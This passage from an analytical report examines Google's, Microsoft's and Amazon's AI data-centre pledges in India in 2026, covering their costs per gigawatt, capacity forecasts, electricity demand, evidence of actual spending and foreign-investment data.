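| Reliance | About $110 billion | Seven years from 2026 | Not stated for the whole sum | – |
| Adani | $100 billion | To 2035 | 5 GW | $20 billion |
| AirTrunk | $30 billion | To 2030 | 5 GW | $6 billion |
| Google | $15 billion | 2026 to 2030 | 1 GW | $15 billion |

Adani's $100 billion plan overlaps with Google's $15 billion plan, because AdaniConneX is the main builder of Google's Visakhapatnam hub. Adani Enterprises expects its operating capacity to grow by about 405 megawatts in the next two to three years, of which 400 will come from the hub's first phase. If both companies include the cost of the buildings, adding their totals counts $5 to 8 billion twice, depending on how much of the hub's gigawatt AdaniConneX builds.

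AirTrunk's plan is the least certain. Brandon How's *AirTrunk signs letters of intent for $42 billion investment* (the title is in Australian dollars) reports that the spending depends on customer demand, supporting infrastructure, undersea cables and help from state governments. One letter of intent covers a 3 GW site in Maharashtra for $21 billion, and another covers 2 GW in the same state. If these make up the whole plan, the first would cost $7 billion per gigawatt and the second about $4.5 billion. This wide gap suggests that AirTrunk has not worked out the costs in detail.

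In February 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hoped for $200 billion of investment, Fortune reported. That figure can't include everything announced by the end of that month, because the three companies' pledges at the time, Adani's plan and Reliance's add up to about $278 billion.

A government factsheet in September listed about $70 billion of investment under way and $90 billion announced, according to IANS's *India’s data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026). The total of $160 billion is a fifth less than the minister had hoped for, even though Amazon had added $13 billion to its pledge in the meantime.

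### India's share of worldwide spending

Amazon expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026 and Microsoft about $170 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Google expects $195 billion to $205 billion, which brings the total for the three companies to about $590 billion. At that rate, they would spend the $80.5 billion pledged for India in about seven weeks.

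| Company | Worldwide capital expenditure, 2026 | Average yearly AI and cloud pledge for India | India's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | $4.2 billion | 1.9% |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Up to $4.4 billion | Up to 2.6% |
| Google | $195 to 205 billion | $3 billion | 1.5% |
| **Total** | **About $590 billion** | **About $11.6 billion** | **2.0%** |

The true shares are probably lower, because the pledges include some pay and running costs that don't count as capital expenditure. The shares will also fall if worldwide spending keeps growing, and Fitzgerald reports that Amazon and Google both expect to spend more in 2027.

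Ordinary changes in the companies' global budgets can exceed what they plan to spend in India in a year. In July Amazon raised its 2026 spending forecast by $20 billion because memory chips had become more expensive (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). The increase is nearly as large as Amazon's entire AI and cloud plan for India. In October Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-centre capacity. The cut is larger than Microsoft's average yearly pledge for India.

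The companies can therefore easily afford the pledges, but they could also postpone them without much difficulty. Higher memory prices also affect India directly, because a pledge fixed in dollars buys fewer servers when they cost more.

India's share of the global data-centre market was 2 to 3% in the financial year that ended in March 2026, and one forecast puts it at roughly 5% by 2030, according to IANS's *India's data centre market to touch $6.8 billion by FY30* (2026). If the three companies put only 2% of their capital expenditure into India, most of that increase in share would have to come from other investors. This comparison is rough because market share and capital expenditure are different measures.

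### Working capacity and the forecasts for 2030

India's data-centre capacity grew from about 0.375 GW in 2020 to 1.57 GW in August 2026, according to the government's factsheet. The government expects nearly 8 GW by 2030.

Other forecasts range from 3 to 12 GW. The lowest is from the investment bank Axis Capital (Times of Oman, *India's data centre capacity may reach 3-3.6 GW by 2030*, 2026), and the highest is from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie (IANS, *India Data Centre Capacity to Surge 40% Annually to 12 GW*, 2026). The ratings company Crisil also made a forecast (IANS, *India’s data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030*, 2026). Two property consultancies published figures in September: JLL (Prokerala, *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029*, 2026) and Cushman & Wakefield (Prokerala, *India's data center capacity surges to 1,789 MW in Jan-June*,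 2026).

| Forecaster | Starting capacity | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Axis Capital | – | 3 to 3.6 GW by 2030 |
| Cushman & Wakefield | 1.79 GW in seven markets, mid-2026 | 5.6 GW by 2030 |
| JLL | 1.6 GW, June 2026 | 6 GW by 2029 |
| Rubix Data Sciences | 1.5 GW, 2025 | 6.5 GW by 2030 |
| Crisil | About 1.5 GW | 7.5 GW by March 2030 |
| Indian government | 1.57 GW, August 2026 | Nearly 8 GW by 2030 |
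| Wood Mackenzie | 2.2 GW, 2025 | 12 GW by 2030 |

The forecasts differ partly because they start from different estimates of current capacity. Wood Mackenzie's figure for 2025 is 40% above the government's for August 2026, so it must include some data centres that the others leave out, or measure their power differently. Wood Mackenzie expects capacity to grow about five and a half times, only slightly more than Crisil and the government do. The same growth from the government's starting point would give 8.6 GW instead of Wood Mackenzie's 12 GW.

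The two property consultancies don't agree on the present market either. JLL counted 85 megawatts of new supply in the first half of 2026 and found 2.8% of capacity vacant. Cushman & Wakefield counted 178 megawatts and put vacancy in rented data centres at 14.9%. A vacancy rate of 2.8% would suggest a severe shortage and 14.9% a comfortable margin, so neither is a safe basis for judging how much more capacity India needs.

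The forecasts also assume very different rates of building. Rubix found that India added 387 MW in 2025, twice as much as in 2024. If India kept adding 387 MW a year, capacity would reach about 3.3 GW at the end of 2030, in the middle of Axis Capital's range. The government's 8 GW would require adding about 1.5 GW a year, four times the 2025 pace. Cushman & Wakefield found only 509 MW under construction in the seven main markets, with another 3,351 MW in planning. However, Crisil reports that customers have committed to nearly half of the upcoming capacity under long-term contracts, which gives builders a reason to finish it.

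Even the high forecasts are small by American standards. Quartz (2026) reported that the research group Epoch AI expected five data centres of a gigawatt or more to open in 2026, any one of which would equal almost two-thirds of India's present capacity. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the United States will complete 183 GW by 2032, with investment of about 3.6% of its GDP a year. The three companies' AI and cloud pledges come to roughly 0.3% of India's GDP a year.

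China is also far ahead of India. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 180 terawatt-hours (180 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in the United States in 2024 and about 100 in China. India's 1.57 GW would use less than 14 terawatt-hours a year even if every site ran at full power.

### What a gigawatt costs

AirTrunk's figure of $6 billion per gigawatt is far below the $41 billion in Van Nieuwerburgh's paper because AirTrunk builds data centres for customers who normally bring their own servers. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure includes servers, which account for about two-thirds of it, or $27 billion. The buildings and their power equipment account for the other $14 billion.

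Other recent estimates of the full cost are close to his. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The total falls to about $30 billion if the gigawatt also covers cooling and other overheads, because the site then holds fewer servers. In October 2026, the investment research firm Bernstein put the cost at $34.6 to 39.5 billion, depending on the accelerator, according to Eastmoney's *海外研选* (2026).

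Nvidia has given a higher figure, $50 billion to $60 billion. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported Bernstein's view that the company was probably looking ahead to later, more expensive generations of chips.

Excluding servers, data centres in India are cheap to build. Adani's estimate for Google's hub works out at about $8 billion per gigawatt. Outlook Business' *Blackstone-backed AirTrunk Bets $30 Bn on India Data Centre Boom by 2030* reported that AirTrunk's existing 600-megawatt pipeline could cost up to $5 billion to develop, or up to $8.3 billion per gigawatt. Crisil expects investors to spend a little over ₹3 lakh crore ($33 billion) on 6 gigawatts, or about $5.6 billion per gigawatt. It says cheaper land, construction and labour make development in India about a fifth cheaper than in several competing Asia-Pacific markets.

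Comparing the Indian investment forecasts therefore requires checking whether they include servers. JLL expects 4.4 GW of new capacity to need $110 billion, while Cushman & Wakefield expects 3.9 GW to need $29.9 billion. JLL's $25 billion per gigawatt must include a lot of computing equipment, and Cushman & Wakefield's $7.7 billion per gigawatt almost certainly doesn't.

Adani's $20 billion per gigawatt fits neither group. It is more than twice the company's estimate for buildings but too little to fill them with AI servers. Adani also builds power stations, so part of its $100 billion may be for electricity supply.

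### What Google's $15 billion can buy

Google would need $35 to 38 billion to build a gigawatt site in India and fill it with AI servers, assuming $8 billion for buildings and $27 to 30 billion for hardware. Its $15 billion pledge would cover about 40% of that. How many megawatts of servers it could buy depends on who pays for the buildings.

| Assumption | Buildings | AI servers Google could install |
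|---|---|---|
| Google pays for a full gigawatt of buildings first | 1,000 MW | 230 to 260 MW |
| Google builds only what it can fill | 395 to 430 MW | 395 to 430 MW |
| Partners pay for the buildings outside the $15 billion | Up to 1,000 MW | 500 to 560 MW |

The second case is very close to the 400-megawatt first phase that Adani has contracted to build. Google may not have planned it that way, but the match suggests that the pledge would pay for roughly one completed phase and that later phases would need more money. These capacity figures are generous because they assume no spending on undersea cables, power lines or energy storage.

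Google's usual mix of spending gives a similar answer. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its technical investment went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres, according to Fitzgerald. Split the same way, $15 billion would include $9.75 billion for servers and networking equipment, enough for about a third of a gigawatt.

Google could get more hardware for its money by using its own TPUs, since it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. But to fill a gigawatt site for $15 billion, it would need hardware at $7 billion per gigawatt, a quarter of the usual estimate. In Bernstein's comparison, the choice of accelerator changes the cost of a site by about an eighth at most. Google could also fill part of the hub with ordinary servers for Search, Maps or YouTube, which cost much less per megawatt. The site could then reach a gigawatt sooner, but with less AI computing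 than the name "AI hub" suggests.

By the same arithmetic, the $53.5 billion that the three companies pledged for AI and cloud is enough to build and equip about 1.5 GW of AI data centres, roughly as much capacity as India has today. This is consistent with JLL's forecast that hyperscalers will build 1.4 GW for their own use in India by 2029.

### How much electricity the data centres would use

India's power stations generate roughly 1,800 terawatt-hours a year. Google's hub would use 8.76 terawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly at its full one gigawatt, about 0.5% of the national supply. Andhra Pradesh uses about 80 terawatt-hours a year, and the hub would add 11% to that. If developers built all nine gigawatts planned around Visakhapatnam, the data centres would use about as much electricity as the whole state does now.

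The strain on individual cities is greater. Crisil expects Visakhapatnam, Mumbai and Hyderabad to receive about three-quarters of India's new capacity. By March 2030, data centres could draw the equivalent of 80% of current peak demand in Visakhapatnam, 60% in Mumbai and 20% in Hyderabad. India could have plenty of power overall and still be unable to deliver it to these cities in time.

Official projections of data-centre power demand in the financial year 2031–32 differ widely. The factsheet cites a Central Electricity Authority estimate that demand could reach 17 GW, and Rubix gives 13.56 GW. In July the junior power minister, Shripad Naik, told Parliament to expect an additional 26.3 GW of demand from AI data centres alone, according to ANI's *AI Data Centre Boom to Drive 26.3 GW Power Demand, Renewables Lead* (2026).

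Naik's figure is hard to reconcile with the government's forecast of 8 GW by 2030. To reach it, India would have to add more than ten times its present capacity in little more than a year. The projection may count developers' requests to connect data centres to the grid, many of which will never be built. Planners still have a reason to prepare for high demand, since a major power line can take longer to build than a data centre. But if the demand doesn't materialise, other electricity customers may have to pay for unused lines.

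Ghanshyam Prasad, who chairs the authority, argues that even 24 to 26 GW would be a small percentage of national demand, according to Webindia123's *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 2426 GW* (2026) (the title omits the dash in "24–26"). At full load, 26 GW of data centres would use about 228 terawatt-hours a year, an eighth of what India generates today. The share would be lower by the time anyone built that much, because demand from homes, factories and air conditioners is growing too, but it would still be a large load for one industry.

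### Why solar power alone isn't enough

Naik expects renewable energy to meet most of the new demand. India has added renewable capacity quickly. Prasad puts the installed total at 308 GW, on the way to about 500 GW by 2030. Most of the recent growth is solar, which produces nothing at night, when data centres need nearly as much power as they do during the day.

A one-gigawatt data centre running only on solar panels and batteries would need about 5 GW of panels. On a clear day the panels might carry the full load for nine hours, so batteries would have to supply 15 gigawatt-hours over the other 15 hours. Charging them would take about 17 gigawatt-hours, because batteries lose some energy. Adding the 9 gigawatt-hours used directly, the panels would have to generate 26 gigawatt-hours a day. In India a gigawatt of panels averages about 5.3 gigawatt-hours a day.

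An AI company could afford this system. At assumed prices of $500 million per gigawatt of panels and $125 per kilowatt-hour of batteries, it would cost about $4.4 billion, an eighth of the price of a full AI site. Land is more of a problem, because five gigawatts of panels would cover roughly 20,000 acres, more than 30 times the area of Google's three campuses.

The weather is a bigger obstacle than the cost. Batteries sized for one night would run out during several cloudy days in the monsoon, and a system large enough to avoid this would be partly unused for the rest of the year. Wind helps because in India it is strongest during the monsoon and also blows at night. But India has added only 14.8 GW of wind capacity since April 2023, compared with 95.4 GW of solar.

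India would also need far more energy storage. Running 26.3 GW of data centres through 15 hours without sun would take almost 400 gigawatt-hours of stored energy every night. Prasad says storage is "picking up" and will arrive "very, very soon", but he did not say how much.

Transmission lines reduce the need for storage by connecting regions with different weather, and they carry solar power to the coast. Many of India's largest solar parks are in the western states of Rajasthan and Gujarat, more than 1,000 kilometres from Google's hub in Visakhapatnam. The hub will depend on the wider grid as well as its own connection. The government's 2022–2032 grid plan would cost about ₹9.16 lakh crore ($102 billion), more than the three companies' pledges combined. It includes batteries and equipment to keep the voltage steady as the share of solar and wind rises.

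Coal fills most of the remaining gap. It generates about 70% of India's electricity, although power stations that don't burn fossil fuels now make up 54.2% of the country's capacity. The two figures differ because a coal plant can run day and night, while solar panels average only about a fifth of their rated output. India added 21.1 GW of coal capacity between April 2023 and June 2026. It added four and a half times as much solar capacity in that time, but the new solar will produce only about 40% more electricity than the new coal plants if those plants run at 70% of capacity.

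A company can therefore buy enough solar power to match its data centre's yearly consumption and still rely on coal at night. If Google's hub drew a full gigawatt from India's current average electricity mix, generating that electricity would release about six million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. New solar farms would reduce the total by displacing coal during the day. To cut the hub's night-time emissions, Google would have to pay for storage, wind or another source that supplies power after dark.

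## How far the pledges have become spending and working capacity

By December 2026 Microsoft had opened a new cloud region in Hyderabad, Amazon had added AI servers to its two existing regions, and Google had broken ground in Visakhapatnam. None of the three had published how much of its pledge it had spent. If they had spent at an even pace, their combined total would have been about $17 billion by the end of the year, but there is far too little public evidence to confirm that.

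| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to customers | Nothing at the new hub; older regions in Mumbai and Delhi | Hyderabad region, since August 2026; three older regions | Mumbai and Hyderabad regions, with newer Nvidia servers since mid-2026 |
| Under construction | First phase of the hub, 400 MW | Later stages in Hyderabad, extent not published | A data centre at Bharat Future City, near Hyderabad |
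| Only announced | The other 600 MW, new subsea cables, a rack-assembly plant | Further expansion of older regions | Most of what the extra $13 billion will buy |
| Who owns the buildings | Adani companies hold the land and AdaniConneX is the main builder | Presumably Microsoft in Hyderabad | Mostly Amazon's Indian subsidiary, it appears |
| What outsiders can check | Land orders, environmental papers, Adani's reports to investors | That the region is open and which services it offers | The subsidiary's yearly accounts, and which servers customers can rent |

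Microsoft announced its region in 2022, and Amazon installed its newest Mumbai servers before it raised its pledge in June. Both companies can count their 2026 spending on these projects towards their pledges, because a pledge covers all spending in its period, including spending already planned. A newly opened data centre is therefore good evidence of progress towards a pledge, but weak evidence that the pledge led to extra spending.

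All three pledges run for four or five years without a yearly schedule, so nobody can show that a company is late until 2029 at the earliest. By then the company may have replaced its pledge, as Amazon did after six months. The announcements also coincided with political events, which favour large round numbers. Microsoft and Amazon each announced a sum around a meeting with Modi, and Google announced its own on the day it signed an agreement with Andhra Pradesh in New Delhi.

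Google's pledge is the easiest to check because the company named one main site and a capacity. Amazon and Microsoft could meet theirs with almost any mix of buildings, servers, wages and running costs.

### Where Google's earlier $10 billion went

In July 2020 Google promised $10 billion for an India Digitization Fund. The fund was to buy shares in Indian companies and pay for infrastructure such as data centres over five to seven years, according to The Logic's *Google launches US$10-billion India Digitization Fund*. That period ends by July 2027.

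Google allocated nearly half the money within days. Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance, announced that Google would pay $4.5 billion for 7.73% of Jio Platforms, his group's digital business (Firstpost, *RIL AGM 2020*, 2020). Google later committed up to $1 billion to Airtel, with $700 million for shares and up to $300 million for joint commercial projects (*Moving forward on the path to India’s growing digital ecosystem*).

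These two deals account for at most $5.5 billion. The other $4.5 billion is much harder to trace, partly because the fund's terms could cover almost anything Google spends in India. Entrepreneur India's *3 Things To Know About Google for India Digitization Fund* lists partnerships and "operational, infrastructure and ecosystem investments" alongside shares.

Some of the money may have gone into equipment. Tofler's *GOOGLE CONNECT SERVICES INDIA PRIVATE LIMITED*, a page on a website that republishes Indian company filings, shows that one Google subsidiary's fixed assets (buildings, machinery and other long-lived property) rose from ₹802 crore in March 2020 to ₹4,285 crore in March 2024. Allowing for depreciation, the subsidiary could have added up to $1 billion of fixed assets over those four years. But part of the rise seems to come from reclassifying existing assets, and nothing in the accounts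 links the assets to the fund.

Google probably kept a large part of its promise, but more than four-fifths of the traceable money bought shares in Jio, a telecoms business. Those purchases did not in themselves build any data centres. The Visakhapatnam pledge is more specific, but the two pledges cover overlapping periods, so a data centre that Google paid for in 2026 could count towards both.

### What AWS's accounts reveal

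In May 2023 AWS said that it had invested $3.7 billion in India between 2016 and 2022 and would invest another $12.7 billion by 2030. The $3.7 billion figure covers past spending, so outsiders can compare it with the accounts of AWS's Indian data-centre company, which appear in Tofler's *AMAZON DATA SERVICES INDIA PRIVATE LIMITED*.

The accounts don't give capital expenditure directly. In the year to March 2025, the company's fixed assets grew by ₹9,478 crore, even after it deducted ₹4,545 crore for depreciation, the yearly reduction in the recorded value of buildings and servers as they age. It must therefore have added about ₹14,000 crore of new assets, ignoring any it sold.

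| Year to March | Fixed assets at year end | Depreciation | Estimated additions | New share capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | ₹10,309 crore | ₹1,834 crore | ₹7,079 crore | ₹7,458 crore |
| 2023 | ₹17,035 crore | ₹2,559 crore | ₹9,286 crore | ₹7,028 crore |
| 2024 | ₹18,839 crore | ₹3,471 crore | ₹5,275 crore | ₹415 crore |
| 2025 | ₹28,316 crore | ₹4,545 crore | ₹14,022 crore | ₹9,760 crore |
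| **Total** | | **₹12,409 crore** | **₹35,661 crore** | **₹24,661 crore** |

AWS's $3.7 billion was about ₹30,900 crore at its own exchange rate and included the cost of running the data centres. By March 2023 the subsidiary had added at least ₹22,700 crore of assets and spent ₹3,900 crore on staff and other running costs over the previous three years. The total of ₹26,600 crore is 14% below AWS's figure. It leaves out depreciation and running costs before April 2020, but includes three months of 2023 and the early spending in Hyderabad. The accounts therefore support the approximate size of AWS's figure but don't confirm the exact sum.

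They also provide a partial check on the $12.7 billion plan, which would require about $3.2 billion every two years if AWS spent the money evenly over eight years. In the two years to March 2025, the subsidiary added assets worth roughly $2.3 billion, or $2.9 billion including running costs. AWS was slightly behind an even pace, but its spending was rising fast, so its December 2025 statement that it was "on track" is believable.

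Amazon's new plan of $21 billion for AI and cloud averages $4.2 billion a year, about two and a half times what the subsidiary added in its best year. Share filings should give an early sign of whether Amazon is investing at that rate. The subsidiary is authorised to issue ₹50,000 crore of share capital and had issued ₹27,944 crore by March 2025. If Amazon follows the plan and keeps funding the subsidiary mainly through new shares, the subsidiary will have to raise that limit well before 2030. Indian companies have to report such changes within weeks.

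Journalists already use these filings. Inc42's *Amazon Strengthens India Data Centre Business With Fresh $198 Mn Infusion* was based on documents that the business intelligence platform Paper.vc found, not on an Amazon announcement.

### Microsoft's $3 billion

Microsoft's earlier pledge is due first. At an event in Bangalore on 7 January 2025, Satya Nadella promised $3 billion over two years, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Nadella Pledges $3 Billion India AI Investment* (2025). In December 2025 Microsoft said it was on track to spend the money by the end of 2026.

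That statement, from the company itself, is the only direct evidence of spending. Customers can test that the Hyderabad region works, but that doesn't show how much Microsoft spent on it or when. *Cloud Companies Are Going All-In on India* (Barhat, 2023) put Microsoft's planned Hyderabad data centre at $2 billion. By September 2026, Deccan Chronicle described the region as part of the company's $20.5 billion commitment. The same buildings may therefore have been counted in two investment totals, and some of the construction money must predate both recent pledges.

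| Company | Promise or claim | Evidence of spending | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion over five to seven years from 2020 | Up to $5.5 billion traceable to Jio and Airtel | Google and Reliance |
| AWS | $3.7 billion spent from 2016 to 2022 | Accounts of about the right size | AWS, and its subsidiary's filings |
| Microsoft | $3 billion by the end of 2026 | "On track" in December 2025 | Microsoft |

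The companies choose what counts as investment, and only AWS's figure has a reasonably good outside check. Still, nothing in this record suggests that they invent their figures.

### Why outside checking is hard

Indian companies usually end their financial year in March and have until about the end of October to file accounts. Accounts covering all of 2026, the first year of the three pledges, therefore won't be due until autumn 2027. A group can also divide its spending among several subsidiaries, as Google does, so one subsidiary's accounts may not show all of it.

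Share capital figures are available sooner but don't show what the money is for. Raiden, Google's subsidiary for the Visakhapatnam hub, had ₹1,600 crore of paid-up capital in mid-2024, according to Tofler's *RAIDEN INFOTECH INDIA PRIVATE LIMITED*. By June 2026 it had risen to ₹9,264 crore, about $1 billion. Google had clearly put much more money into Raiden, but perhaps not for Visakhapatnam.

Raiden had other data centres to equip. In 2022 it leased 464,000 square feet at an Adani data centre in Noida, near Delhi, for ₹11 crore a month, according to a report listed on NDTV's *Raiden Infotech Google* page. Business Standard's *Google to come up with 381,000 sq ft data centre* reported that Raiden was also party to a 28-year lease in Navi Mumbai, with rent of ₹1,144 crore over the first ten years. These lease records give a site, a size and a price, and a similar record for Visakhapatnam would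 help to separate Google's costs from Adani's.

Figures for foreign direct investment (FDI) leave out much of the spending. Between April 2021 and March 2025, AWS's subsidiary raised ₹24,661 crore in new share capital but added ₹35,661 crore of assets. It apparently paid for most of the difference from its own income, so a count of new foreign shares would have left out about 30% of the added assets.

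The gap could be much larger at Google's hub, where the buildings could cost over $3 billion but add only a few hundred million to India's FDI. AdaniConneX expects to borrow 70 to 80% of the $3.1 to 3.3 billion it needs for the first phase. Any loans from Indian banks aren't FDI, and neither are Google's payments for using the buildings. The American company EdgeConneX owns half of AdaniConneX, and its share of the remaining money might be $0.3 to 0.5 billion.

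India's published trade statistics don't show when the companies' servers arrive, because they classify imports by product and country, not by buyer. Individual customs records could show this, but publishing an importer's customs details has generally been an offence since 2022.

The state incentives offer a better way to check spending. Andhra Pradesh will pay a 10% subsidy on plant and machinery for Google's hub, so each ₹100 crore it pays out should correspond to ₹1,000 crore of purchases. Refunds of sales tax on construction would show roughly how much building work the companies had paid for. If the state published these payments every year, residents could follow the project's progress until the subsidies reached their limits. The most useful figures the companies could publish would be their yearly capital expenditure in India, with pay and running costs listed separately, and the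 megawatts in operation.

### What the latest foreign investment data show

India received $58.85 billion of foreign equity investment in the financial year to March 2026, 18% more than the year before, according to India Briefing's *India FDI Inflows Reach US$58.85 Bn in FY 2025-26* (2026). The three pledges average about $17 billion a year, which would equal 29% of that total if it all came as equity. Spending on this scale should eventually be visible in the national figures.

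The latest data, for April to September 2026, are encouraging but inconclusive. India's foreign direct investment equity inflows rose 20% from a year earlier to $42.33 billion, of which $10.09 billion went to computer software and hardware, according to Times of Oman's *India's FDI equity inflows grow 20% to USD 42.33 billion* (2026). The United States supplied $6.89 billion across all industries. That is less than the $8.5 billion the three companies would spend in six months at their average pace, but more than the $5.8 billion they would spend on AI and cloud alone.

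Either the three companies are spending below the average so far, or much of their money doesn't appear as American equity, and both are likely. American companies often invest through Singapore or Mauritius, the two largest sources of equity in those months.

Quarterly figures are too erratic to show whether the pledges have become spending. IANS's *India clocks 6 per cent rise in FDI at $19.81 bn* (2026) reported that equity from the United States fell by 76% to $1.34 billion in April to June. Subtracting that from the half-year total leaves $5.55 billion for July to September. Inflows into computer software and hardware rose from $2.84 billion to $7.25 billion over the same two quarters. The increase followed Amazon's June announcement, but the sector includes thousands of other companies.

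The figures for individual states are also a poor guide to where the money is going. Amazon's data-centre subsidiary has its registered office in Delhi, and Raiden's is in Mumbai. If the statistics record investment by registered office, money for Hyderabad or Visakhapatnam could appear under Delhi or Maharashtra, which received the most foreign equity of any state or territory.

Some news reports use net FDI, which subtracts money that foreign investors take out and money that Indian companies invest abroad. It was minus $4.9 billion in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *India's net FDI turns negative in September, records $4.9 billion outflow* (2026). For April to September it was $8.8 billion, up from $7.4 billion a year earlier. Net FDI matters for the rupee, but it can't be used to judge how much of the pledged money has been spent. If Google brought in $1 billion while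 another investor sold $1 billion of Indian shares and took the money home, net FDI would not change, even though Google would have the money to build.

### What could slow or shrink the spending

#### Weaker demand

The companies expect demand to keep growing. Puneet Chandok, the head of Microsoft in India, thinks that over 70% of the country's data-centre capacity will be built within five or six years, because of AI, rules on where data is kept and growing demand from businesses, according to Business Standard's *India set for major data centre push in 5-6 years* (2026). Microsoft sells cloud services, so the forecast is more a sign of its confidence than independent evidence. The mid-2026 estimates of vacant space differ too much to confirm or refute the forecast.

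The weaker rupee could also reduce demand. The dollar and rupee figures for foreign equity imply that a dollar cost about ₹95 in April to September 2026, up from ₹86 a year earlier. A weaker rupee makes construction cheaper for an American company, but servers are priced largely in dollars. Cloud providers would have to charge Indian customers more rupees to earn the same return.

#### Expensive chips and late deliveries

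In 2026 higher memory prices raised Amazon's worldwide budget, and late deliveries reduced Microsoft's. In India, late deliveries would slow the spending, while higher prices would make the dollar pledges easier to meet. If servers cost 25% more, the same budget buys a fifth fewer of them, so a company could spend everything it pledged and still install less computing than it had planned.

#### Grid connections and land

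Power is more likely to delay the later phases than the first ones. Crisil's 2026 forecast for Visakhapatnam implies that the city's grid would have to grow very quickly by 2030, and Google has said it won't build where power is short unless it can develop more power.

Land disputes have so far caused Google little delay. The court challenges to its hub were still open in the autumn of 2026 but do not appear to have stopped construction. The risk of delay is greater for projects still being planned, such as Reliance's at Bhogapuram, because opponents can organise earlier.

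#### A tax from Washington

On 20 November 2026 President Donald Trump said that American technology companies building AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reports that he gave no details of how he would enforce it and had not yet told his officials. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, so the threat may never take effect. But Outlook India's *Trump AI Data Centre Tax Threat* (2026) soon asked whether it could affect India's $160 billion of planned data-centre investment, including the Amazon, Microsoft and Google projects.

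Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that Trump had an important point about keeping advanced AI development in the United States, but that ordinary cloud services have to be near their customers. He argued that data centres in New Jersey can't serve Helsinki, just as a power station in New Jersey couldn't light it (INDIA New England News' *Microsoft Defends Global Data Center Expansion Amid Trump's Threat of Penalties* (2026)). The comparison is exaggerated, because email and many business programs work well enough across an ocean. Smith's argument is stronger in India, where some data, such as payment records, legally has to stay in the country.

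If the US government accepted Smith's distinction, Microsoft's Hyderabad region and most of Amazon's cloud business in India would be fairly safe. Google would have more to lose because it plans to train large models at Visakhapatnam as well as run them, and to serve customers abroad. It could instead only run finished models for Indian customers there, but it might then need less than a gigawatt. Google could also move the later phases elsewhere, since India accounts for so little of its worldwide spending.

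## What the investments do for India's AI ambition

IANS's July 2026 story presented the pledges as a boost to India's ambition to become an AI "powerhouse". The term has no agreed definition, but most of what people mean by it can be measured: the computing in the country, the models made there, the number of skilled people, how widely people use AI, and how much of the income stays in India. The pledges will add a great deal of computing but do much less for the other four, least of all for Indian models.

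### Where India stands in 2026

India had about 3% of the world's data-centre capacity in February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026), though it has almost 18% of the world's people. Much of that capacity holds ordinary servers rather than AI chips. The best-documented stock of AI chips is a pool of about 38,000 GPUs that Indian companies rent out under a government scheme. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the server and cooling, they would draw about 53 megawatts. The first phase of Google's hub is more than seven times that size.

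Indian companies and universities make their own models, but none is among the most capable in the world. An unnamed official told Business Standard that some had reached up to 80% of the "capacity" of the leading ones (*Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*, 2026). The official named no test, and such percentages can mislead. If the best model answers 90% of a test's questions correctly and an Indian one answers 72%, the Indian model has 80% of the best model's score but makes nearly three times as many mistakes.

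India's main strength in AI is its people. In August 2026 the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told Parliament that a Stanford University index ranked India third in the world for AI, and that Indians were the second-largest group of contributors to AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub (ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026)). Over 1.5 million engineering graduates enter the workforce each year, according to IANS. Kashmir Reader reports that India also has more than 1,800 global capability centres (foreign companies' own offices for engineering and other skilled work), and that over 500 of them focus on AI.

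India is much weaker in research spending. It spent only 0.64% of its GDP on research and development in 2021, and private companies supplied just over a third of that, according to Policy Circle's *RDI Fund puts India’s deep-tech financing model to test*. China spent about 2.4% and the United States about 3.5%. Many Indian engineers therefore work on other countries' research.

AI use in India is growing fast. ChatGPT's Indian users quadrupled in the year to August 2025, according to a Sam Altman post quoted in Open Magazine's *Silicon Valley Bets Billions on India* (2025). Six months later he reported 100 million weekly users, about 7% of the population. The fourfold growth came before any of the three pledges, so it can't have depended on them.

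Income is the hardest to measure, because nobody appears to publish how much of Indians' spending on AI stays in the country. Google's estimates for its hub suggest that the United States will gain more than India. Access Partnership, a consultancy Google commissioned, expects the hub to add at least $15 billion to American GDP between 2026 and 2030, Open Magazine reported. That is at least $3 billion a year, more than four times the $688 million of yearly local activity that Google expects from the data centre. The two estimates may use different methods, so the ratio is rough.

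Nearly four-fifths of the cost of an AI data centre is computing hardware, most of it imported. India keeps the rest of the construction spending, the wages, the electricity payments and some tax, but most of the profit from selling the computing power goes to the American parent company.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The central government has its own AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore ($1.25 billion at the time) over five years. The money is for computing, models, datasets, applications, training, start-ups and safety work.

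The government invites companies to bid to supply the 38,000 GPUs, which it doesn't own. The winners include Reliance's Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and the data-centre company Yotta. In the first three rounds, the lowest bids averaged about ₹115 an hour per GPU, and about ₹140 for Nvidia's H100, a powerful chip first sold in 2022, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

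Start-ups and researchers pay less than the bid price, and the government pays the difference. Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* reports a subsidised price of ₹92 an hour for an H100, which would mean a subsidy of about a third. The Press Information Bureau's ₹65 is presumably an average over all types of chip. Ashwini Vaishnaw put the world price at $2.5 to 3 (₹225 to 270) an hour (Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*), so a qualifying Indian start-up pays well under half the usual rate.

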